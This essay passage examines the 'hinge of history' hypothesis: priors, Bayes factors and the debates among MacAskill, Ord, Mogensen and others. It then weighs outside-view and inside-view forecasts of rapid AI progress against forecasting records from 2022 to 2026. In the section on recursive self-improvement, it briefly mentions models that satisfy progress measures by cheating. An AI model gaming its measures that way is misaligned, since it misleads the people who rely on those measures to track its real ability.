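By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. A factor of 100 would raise the probability of the hinge hypothesis to only one in a million. MacAskill describes the case for a time of perils or value lock-in as an informal argument that few outsiders have examined closely. He sees no reason to give it millions of times the weight of a good trial.

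### A fishy conclusion

However, a tiny prior does not by itself make a claim hard to believe, because ordinary observations can have enormous Bayes factors. A shuffled pack of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, yet someone who deals it face up can be quite sure which order it was in.

MacAskill replies that the hinge hypothesis is more like dealing a supposedly shuffled pack and finding every suit in perfect order. He calls such a result *fishy* because another explanation, which is not wildly improbable, would make it likely. The obvious explanation for the ordered cards is that nobody shuffled them, just as the obvious explanation for someone seeming to be among the most influential people ever is that they have reasoned badly.

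If 1% of a hundred trillion people mistakenly conclude that they are among the million most influential, a trillion people are wrong, compared with at most a million who are right. MacAskill suspects that people like Parfit and himself are prone to this mistake because they want the world to do more about extinction, and so benefit if others think the risk is high.

The estimate of a trillion depends on what the evidence is. People at any time could feel that their own time is important. But if the evidence includes facts such as living in a civilisation that has never left its home planet, most of the hundred trillion could not share it, and far fewer people could make the same mistake.

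*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* also considers the possibility that our time seems so influential because we are in a simulation. If future people run detailed computer simulations of their past, they will probably favour important times, just as historians now study the Industrial Revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. Someone who seems to live at the most influential time would then be unusually likely to be in a simulation. A simulated world probably has a short future, and whoever runs it can start another, so preventing extinction inside it matters less. MacAskill prefers the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for our time being the most influential are weak.

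Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from AI, replied that simulations need not change what people should do. In his example, a person at the hinge can affect 10⁶⁰ future people and has 10⁵⁰ simulated copies, each of which can affect only its own life. A person at an ordinary time can affect 10⁵⁵ people and has 10⁴² copies. If the real person and all their copies make the same choice, nearly all the consequences come from the real person, and the hinge matters most. But someone who counts only the effects of their own choice must multiply the number of people they could affect by the small chance that they are real. Their expected influence is then over 10¹⁰ people at the hinge and 10¹³ at the ordinary time, so the ordinary time matters more. Which time matters more therefore depends on which way of counting is right, and that is disputed in decision theory.

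### Ord's declining prior

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on threats to humanity's survival, thinks MacAskill's argument depends mostly on its low prior and that this prior is wrong. In the discussion below *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argues that the prior probability of a century being the most influential should decline over time. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so a decisive event in one century rules out decisive events in all later ones.

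Ord illustrates this with a rule known as Laplace's law of succession. Suppose a decisive event has the same chance *p* of happening in every century, but nobody knows *p*, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of getting through *n* centuries without the event is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which works out to 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of getting through *n* + 1 centuries is 1/(*n* + 2). So if the event has not happened in *n* centuries, the chance that it happens in the next one is

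1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = 1/(*n* + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the formula gives about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, that gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1. The formula then becomes 1/(2*n* + 2), which gives about 1 in 4,000.

Ord prefers to measure time by the number of lives that have ended rather than by years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of history so far instead of a two-thousandth. The chance that ours is the most influential time becomes about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior, and fairly ordinary evidence could raise either figure above 1 in 10.

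MacAskill answered that the result depends on when the counting starts. Counting centuries from the Industrial Revolution gives a chance of about 1 in 5, while counting from the first mammals gives about 1 in 2 million. Counting lives instead of centuries reduces this problem, because populations were small for most of the past, but doesn't remove it.

He also objected that the probabilities need not add up to one. Suppose the first person ever to live knows that there will be three people in all. Laplace's rule gives the first a chance of 1/2 of being the most influential. The second gets 1/2 × 1/3 and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, for a total of

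1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4

But one of the three must be the most influential. The rule gives equally odd results for other superlatives. The first human would have to put their chance of being the strongest person ever at 50%, even knowing that billions would follow.

Ord replied that he would not use the rule for superlatives when the total population is known. He would use it where the future population is radically uncertain, or where an event happening once prevents it from happening later. His reply is fair because he and MacAskill were assigning probabilities to different claims. Someone must be the most influential person, whereas a lock-in may never happen. For a lock-in, the missing quarter is the chance that none of the three sees one.

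Ord also thinks that MacAskill's prior implies too much. If extinction or lock-in happened in the next century, that century or this one could easily be the most influential. A prior that gives both centuries almost no chance of being the most influential therefore gives near-term extinction or lock-in almost no chance too, before anyone has studied what might cause them.

But Ord's prior, unlike MacAskill's, predicts that the hinge is already in the past, a defect Ord acknowledged. Under Laplace's rule, humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event.

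This weakens Ord's suggestion that people who are unsure which prior to use should end up with a substantial probability. If someone gives Ord's prior a weight of 10%, a 1 in 20 chance contributes 0.5% to the total. But counted in lives, history so far amounts to about 20 periods like the next century, and under Ord's prior the chance of getting through them all was only 1 in 21. The prior's weight should therefore fall to about half a percent, and its contribution to roughly 1 in 4,000. That is much lower than Ord's figure but still tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 100 million.

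### When extinction may be near

The hypothesis MacAskill tests includes the assumption that humanity has a vast future. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that Parfit meant something different. For Parfit, our time is the hinge of history because humanity might not survive it. If people knew that trillions would follow them, they would also know that extinction was not near, and preventing it would not be urgent.

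Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. It is then tempting to calculate the prior as 1 divided by that expected number. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* originally did something similar. It gave humanity a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, took this to mean an expected million centuries, and put the prior for the present century at 1 in a million. (MacAskill raised this to 1 in 100,000 because people who live later have fewer people after them to affect.)

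The self-sampling assumption requires a different calculation. It gives a separate probability for each possible population, and we must average those probabilities. If *N* is the number of people in millions, the chance of being in the top million is 1/*n* when *N* equals *n*. The overall chance is the sum, over every possible *n*, of

(1/*n*) × Pr(*N* = *n*)

This is the average of 1/*N*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of *N*.

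William Kiely had made the same point in reply to MacAskill in 2019, using centuries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out this century, and that otherwise it lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The average is about 900 centuries, which would suggest a prior of 1/900, or 0.11%. But if humanity does die out this century, the present century is certain to be the most influential one left, because it is the only one. The correct prior is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 10.09%. The possibility of extinction this century contributes almost nothing to the average of *N* but nearly all of the average of 1/*N*.

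Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If we also assume that otherwise a trillion trillion people will follow, the average of *N* is about 9 × 10¹⁷ million people, and 1 divided by that average is roughly one in a million trillion. The average of 1/*N* is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times higher. Raising a prior of 1 in 77,000 to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600, instead of the roughly 10¹⁷ needed from one in a million trillion.

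MacAskill had accepted the mathematical point when Kiely made it, but answered that being the most influential person in a small population matters much less than being the most influential in a huge one. He concluded that people who care about the long run should consider only the cases with a vast future, where the prior is still tiny.

Kiely replied that a future can be short because people failed to act. If a generation dies out from a danger it could have prevented, it had the power to bring the vast future about. Leaving that generation out because few people followed it would exclude the situation Parfit was worried about. This seems right for preventable extinction, though the reply does not help if nobody could have averted the danger.

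### Being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks the surprising thing is how early we seem to live, not how influential we seem to be. Suppose 100 trillion people will ever live. The first 100 billion, roughly the number born so far, make up 1 in 1,000 of them, and the ten billion most influential make up 1 in 10,000. Being among the most influential is therefore only ten times as improbable as being born this early, and if the future is that large, we already know we were born early.

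Taking this into account changes the probability a great deal. By the usual rule for conditional probabilities, the chance that an early person is among the ten billion most influential is

(share of the most influential who live early) × (1/10,000) / (1/1,000)

which is a tenth of that share. If half of the most influential people live early, an early person has a 1 in 20 chance of being one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The figures for the top million would be 10,000 times lower, but that group is so small that most people alive at the most influential time would not belong to it either.

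The important question is how much influence is concentrated early in history. Shlegeris thinks it is reasonable to expect a lot. A single disaster can wipe out a small population on one planet, but not a civilisation spread over many stars. Technology that endangers everyone may also arrive before technology that ends the danger for good. MacAskill agrees that being early should raise the probability enormously, but he thinks Ord's rule raises it too much, because knowledge accumulates and could make later people more influential.

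Shlegeris draws a different lesson from the self-sampling argument. If it is astonishing to be so early, the natural conclusion is that we are not really early, because the future is short or we live in a simulation. The surprise of being early would not be a reason to think that early people lack influence.

He also criticised what the original argument implied about extinction. If humanity has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and every century is equally dangerous, the risk of extinction in each century is only about one in a billion. It seems strange to infer from the length of an imagined future that nuclear war and engineered diseases pose almost no risk of extinction. MacAskill avoided this problem by making the claim conditional on a long future, a step Mogensen later criticised.

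Shlegeris's last point is that if money can grow for thousands of years, people near the start of history can do far more good by investing than almost anyone who comes later. That would make them just as extraordinary as people living at the hinge. MacAskill does not contradict himself, because his definition leaves out investment. But anyone who doubts the hinge hypothesis because it makes the present special has the same reason to doubt the case for investing.

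### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that influence has been increasing because people have gained knowledge and opportunities. He expects both to keep growing, so later people should be more influential than we are.

He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have spent money trying to improve the long-run future directly or passed it on to us. They might have believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose from straw. They had no idea how long humanity might last, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. They probably also accepted slavery and torture, so even sincere efforts to do good could have caused harm. The comparison with 1970 is closer, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and few philosophers studied the ethics of future populations before Parfit's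 1984 book.

Today's knowledge has large gaps too. Suppose a donor now has a 60% chance of choosing well, while a donor a century later would have an 80% chance. If a good choice is worth the same at both times, leaving the money to the later donor does a third more good on average, even without interest.

Shulman disagreed about the recent past, pointing out that pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing had discussed the dangers of AI and that scientists had worried about biological weapons for decades. MacAskill then withdrew his claim that nobody could have known about these risks. Shulman also argued that the first people to work on a problem often achieve the most, since founding a field does more than making an established field 1% larger. He thought 1960 might well have been a better time than the present for one more altruist to work directly on reducing long-run risks.

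*Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a commentary on MacAskill's chapter, questions the assumption of moral progress. Societies may seem morally worse the further back we look only because they thought less like us. If values drift instead of improving, a donor has less reason to trust later people to use the money well.

Mogensen finds the definition of influence unclear in ways that matter to the argument. MacAskill says we should use our own probabilities to judge how much good people in the past could have done. By those probabilities, an ignorant person in 1600 may have had excellent options without knowing it. Ignorance lowers that person's influence only if we also ask what they would have chosen. Mogensen accepts that the definition might be repaired if we imagine that people in the past were trying to do the most good, use their beliefs to predict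 their choices, and use ours to judge the results.

He finds it harder to fix the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values through its religious institutions as direct spending. One natural definition of investment is using resources now for a benefit in the distant future. But under that definition, almost everything worth doing would be investment for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, so they would have no choice to make between spending and investing.

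Even with a clear definition, the inductive argument compares the wrong things. A donor has to choose between spending now and investing now, so the trend that matters is in how much more good one does than the other. If spending had steadily become ten times as effective since 1600, and investing had always done just as much good as spending, that history would give a donor today no reason to prefer investing.

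Mogensen also notes a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. The second implies that people today are more influential than anyone before them. If claims to be extraordinary deserve a very low prior, this one does too, since about 100 billion people lived before us.

### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill grants that two features of the present should raise the probability a great deal. The first is that all of humanity lives on a single planet, so one disaster could kill everyone. The population and economy are also tiny compared with those of an interstellar civilisation, so each person controls a larger share of all resources. And ideas can reach almost anyone immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star takes about four years.

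He thinks living on one planet matters less than it seems to. An asteroid that could end civilisation is very unlikely to hit Earth in any given century. Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and attributes almost two thirds of that risk to AI. An AI able to kill everyone on one planet could probably reach a second. People may also stay mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case living on one planet would not set this century apart.

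The second feature is unusually fast economic and technological growth, which cannot last for thousands of years. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, those technologies are most likely to appear when people are inventing things quickly. Suppose the most influential time has only a 10% chance of falling in a period of fast growth, and that this period lasts 10,000 years. If that chance is spread evenly over the period's hundred centuries, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most influential.

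MacAskill considers this the best argument for the hypothesis, but it applies to the next several centuries as much as to this one. Fast growth could also reduce the influence of people who care about the far future, because they have an advantage in slow projects that others neglect, and such projects are hard to plan when the world is changing quickly. He concludes that influence could easily peak in the next few millennia, but probably not now.

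For a donor, the next thousand years may be the only ones that matter, because money saved today is unlikely to last much longer than that. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* supposes that the best time to spend it will be a 20-year period within that thousand. On that assumption, the prior probability that we are in that period now is 1 in 50, which calls for some scepticism but not overwhelming evidence. MacAskill replies that even a small chance of passing money on for longer could matter, since a fund that lasted that long might own a large part of the world's wealth.

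In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". That is 100 to 1,000 times his prior of 1 in 100,000, and the increase comes from broad facts such as fast growth and our living on a single planet. He therefore gave informal arguments from those facts at least as much weight as evidence that statisticians call decisive. Raising the probability to one in ten would take a further Bayes factor of between 11 and 111, so the low prior alone cannot rule out that more specific evidence, such as evidence about AI, would be enough.

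## How should past false alarms be weighed against the evidence about the present?

People can judge a claim that AI is about to change the course of history in two ways. The *outside view* is based on how often similar claims have been right, while the *inside view* is based on the causes and details of the case itself, such as how fast AI systems are improving and why. Past false alarms matter a great deal in the outside view and very little in the inside view, so people can agree about the history and the test results and still reach opposite conclusions.

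### Choosing the comparison class

The outside view depends on which cases count as similar. William Miller, Henry Adams and Heinz von Foerster all named dates for a transformation, and all their dates passed. Compared with these forecasts, one that names 2027 looks like another mistake. But farming and industry both changed the growth rate of the world economy, and AI looks like a plausible third case if it is grouped with them.

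Comparing AI with inventions that changed the growth rate is unfair because those inventions were chosen for having changed it, and nobody yet knows whether AI will. Collections of claims that "this time is different" have the opposite bias, because people mostly use that phrase for claims that failed.

It is better to choose cases by features that people could see beforehand. Steam, electricity and computers were all versatile technologies that kept improving, and each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. That comparison suggests that AI's effects will be large but slow to arrive. Forecasts by AI researchers are another possible class, and their early record is poor. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

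A false alarm should also reduce our trust in some kinds of evidence more than others. Miller's failure counts against calculating dates from the Book of Daniel, which no AI forecaster does. Von Foerster fitted a curve to population data and extended it, which is much closer to how people forecast AI. His failure is a good reason to trust extended curves less, but not to doubt measurements of what AI systems can do today.

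### MacAskill's change of mind

In 2019, William MacAskill gave at most a 1% chance that this is the most influential century, but he has since moved towards the inside view. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He also expected very rapid technological change soon afterwards, perhaps a century's worth in a decade.

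MacAskill illustrates the difference between the two views with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020, the outside view was that the world rarely changes much from one year to the next. The inside view was that infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every five days, a thousand become a million in fifty days. Both views extend a trend, but infections could not keep growing exponentially without disrupting ordinary life. MacAskill thinks the trends in AI capabilities and economic growth may be related in the same way.

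MacAskill had been informally checking which style of reasoning predicted better, and thought the inside view had won on the pandemic, the date of the vaccine, solar power and AI progress. This is weak evidence, as he partly admitted when he said "I wish I had done it more formally". He did not describe a list of predictions fixed in advance or a count of the inside view's failures. If the two styles were equally good, the inside view would win all four cases in a set chosen beforehand one time in sixteen, but that calculation doesn't apply to cases remembered afterwards. He also credited people in his own intellectual community, whose successes he was especially likely to hear about.

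Solar power is an awkward example. Ramez Naam, who had foreseen its rise by 2011, is sceptical that AI will cause an intelligence explosion by improving itself, as he explains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). A forecast that solar costs will keep falling could also count as an outside view, since it relies on a long record of falling costs.

MacAskill's other reasons concern AI directly. Models had begun to do well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had measured the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. He also argued that AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. If AI spending starts at 0.1% of output and its share triples every year, it passes 10% in a little over four years and can then triple only twice more. MacAskill therefore expects unusually large progress towards human-level AI in the next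 five to ten years.

This argument is stronger than the tally because it gives a specific reason why one decade should differ from those before and after it. But it shows only that the resources going into AI will grow unusually fast, not that they will be enough. British railways also grew from almost nothing to a large share of the economy only once. The argument also implies that progress will slow if AI still falls well short of human abilities when spending levels off.

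### A forecasting record

The Forecasting Research Institute kept the kind of record that MacAskill's tally lacked. In 2022 it asked 80 superforecasters, people with a history of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Participants also tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

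Four of the questions concerned AI test results. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
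| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a Bayes factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the Bayes factors for all four results gives about 65. That is too high because the results are not independent. Faster progress in language models probably caused all four surprises.

On questions in their own fields, experts were overall almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology too, and that optimism made their errors larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster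 had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The results therefore show that people underestimated AI, but they don't show that the inside view is generally better. The two groups also represent the inside and outside views imperfectly, since experts know the history of their fields and superforecasters study details.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow trends and about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts no change will miss every turning point but still be right in almost every ordinary year, so a rule's good average score is little evidence of how well it would handle turning points.

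The Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so the scores can't show whose view of human extinction deserves more trust.

People who expected very fast progress have a track record too. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might surpass people within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, developments that the scenario fitted into twelve months would take sixteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but on these figures the scenario overestimated progress by less than the superforecasters underestimated it.

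In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams judges that believers in fast progress seem to have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. That seems right for test scores. But neither group's record has yet tested the larger claim that the AI these believers expect would quickly transform the economy.

### How strong does the evidence need to be?

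In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) accepts the common view that such a large claim needs extraordinary evidence, but argues that the claim is less extraordinary than it sounds. He uses *transformative AI* to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", especially AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers.

Karnofsky argues that this century is already unusual, whatever AI does. Growth at the modern rate can't last for thousands of years, so people already live in a rare and temporary period. He also cites a prior that Tom Davidson calculated from little more than how long researchers had tried to build artificial general intelligence and how much effort they had put in. It works somewhat like Toby Ord's declining prior, and gives about an 8% chance of success by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky takes past hype about AI into account,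 but thinks people exaggerate how much there was, even at its peak from 1956 to 1973.

This is a good reply to anyone who starts from a prior of one in a hundred million. That prior concerns the most influential people who will ever live, but transformative AI could arrive without making this century the most important one. If ten revolutions of similar size are still to come, an AI revolution this century has at most a modest chance of being the most important of them.

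Even a lower burden of proof has to be met with evidence, and the forecasts Karnofsky used are now dated. In the table on his blog, Cold Takes, a survey of AI researchers implied about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2060. An estimate based on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain gave a 50% chance by about 2055. Several well-known forecasters now give dates more than twenty years earlier, though it is too soon to tell who is right.

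In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that such a bold claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given, and that several obstacles make it unlikely. Good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold back a whole process, and computers face physical limits. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

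To illustrate the dispute, suppose that each doubling of AI capability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first three doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 1, 1.5, 2.25 | progress slows |
| 2 times as much | 1, 1, 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as much | 1, 0.75, 0.56 | progress accelerates |

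In the last row, the times add up to no more than four years however many doublings there are, so progress would keep accelerating until it reached some limit. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, so the finding by Nicholas Bloom and others that research productivity is falling supports Thorstad's general point but doesn't show that self-improvement will fizzle out. The outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty rises compared with the help AI provides, and nobody has measured that well.

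Thorstad also criticises the idea of a temporary *time of perils* in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Even if the danger is temporary, the case for an exceptionally pivotal present depends on it being both severe and short. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1% in every later one. Removing this century's risk then adds about 20 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk stays at 20% for twenty centuries before dropping to 1%, removing this century's risk adds only about 1.3 centuries. Thorstad doubts that space travel or growing wisdom would reduce the risk so much so soon.

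Thorstad's two objections support each other. One of the main reasons to expect the dangerous period to be short is that superhuman AI might end it by preventing later disasters, and that reason no longer holds if AI does not improve itself explosively.

### The positions in November 2026

The disagreement about self-improvement became more pressing when METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast much shorter timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

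From METR's figures, they calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They then made new forecasts by several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods extend recent data from the same company. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times and AI causes 80% of it, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.2.

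The group's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident". Good forecasters change their minds when evidence surprises them, but people who became more confident just before a large revision were probably too confident, and they could be again.

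The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind, having thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems with million-dollar rewards. Williams adds that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

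Patel accepts that AI has been better at proving statements than at inventing new fields of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies care more about whether a method works than about why. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which a friend of his believes researchers could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas. A persistent AI that combines known ideas might find many such inventions.

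A critic objected that the hard part of AI research is choosing a measure of progress that models can't satisfy by cheating. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also conceded that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His forecast therefore depends on narrow skill at AI research leading to general ability, the step with the least direct evidence.

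Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can produce such an explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel's (2026) interview with him and Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI will start a long chain of improvements using a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that society needs a serious plan, because even a 10 to 20% chance is high for something so consequential.

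Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon AI has its effects. In medicine, for example, AI could invent drugs much faster while clinical trials still took years. They treat such delays as problems to solve and ask whether regulators could make testing faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

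Erdil questions how fast AI will improve, while Kapoor and colleagues focus mostly on what happens after it does. Williams observes that the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. Someone could therefore reject every forecast for 2027 and still think AI will be a turning point.

### The same evidence with two priors

Two people might assess the claim that within ten years AI will make technology advance several times faster than it does now. One compares it with earlier announcements of a new age and starts with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The other compares it with the arrival of powerful new technologies and starts with 1 in 10. Both numbers are invented. The two people agree on the Bayes factor for each piece of evidence.

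| Evidence | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| AI test results have beaten most forecasts | 4 |
| AI seems to be speeding up research at one company | 5 |
| AI agents do badly at open-ended research | 0.5 |
| AI has no clear effect on national productivity yet | 0.8 |

The product of these is 8. The first person's odds rise from 1:999 to 8:999, a probability of about 0.8%. The second person's odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, or about 47%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but their probabilities still differ by a factor of almost sixty.

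The result also depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent of each other. Better AI could explain both the test results and the faster research, so multiplying 4 by 5 may count the same fact twice. If the combined factor should be 8 instead of 20, the total drops to 3.2 and the probabilities to 0.3% and 26%.

Past false alarms are a reason for the first person's low prior, and they would justify giving little weight to the mere fact that many people feel they live at a turning point. But if that person also dismisses METR's measurements because earlier predictions were wrong, they are counting the same false alarms twice.

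Someone who finds both priors equally reasonable should average them before considering the evidence. The average is about 5%, and a factor of 8 raises it to 30%. This is much closer to the second person's answer than to the first's, because the higher prior supplies nearly all of the average. A sceptic therefore has to be quite sure that the low prior is right.

### What would separate the views

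Some of the disagreements should become easier to settle by 2030.

| Observation | Expected if AI research soon runs itself | Expected if other things hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress at leading companies in 2027 and 2028 | far above twice the old rate, and rising | about twice the old rate, or less |
| Expert reviews of open-ended research by AI agents | reviewers begin to accept much of it | reviewers keep rejecting most of it |
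| AI progress once spending stops growing quickly | continues or speeds up | slows down |
| Share of adults in work, and growth in output per hour, by 2030 | large changes | changes within the usual range |

The last row is mainly a test of Kapoor and colleagues' view. If AI did nearly all AI research by 2028 but productivity still grew at its usual rate in 2030, Patel would have been right about research and Kapoor and colleagues about the economy. They plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with better models, which will show whether the gap between open-ended research and checkable tasks is closing. The Forecasting Research Institute's next group of questions also comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

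Erdil also made predictions that, if wrong, could show that even his slower view is too fast. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

A deliberate slowdown would make the test less informative, because the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes there won't be one. Without a slowdown, what happens by the end of 2027 will be useful but not decisive evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers by then, and another gives 10%. If it happens, the result favours the first forecaster by a factor of 6. If it doesn't, it favours the second by a factor of only 2.25 (0.9/0.4), so a single missed date should make people more sceptical but shouldn't settle the question.
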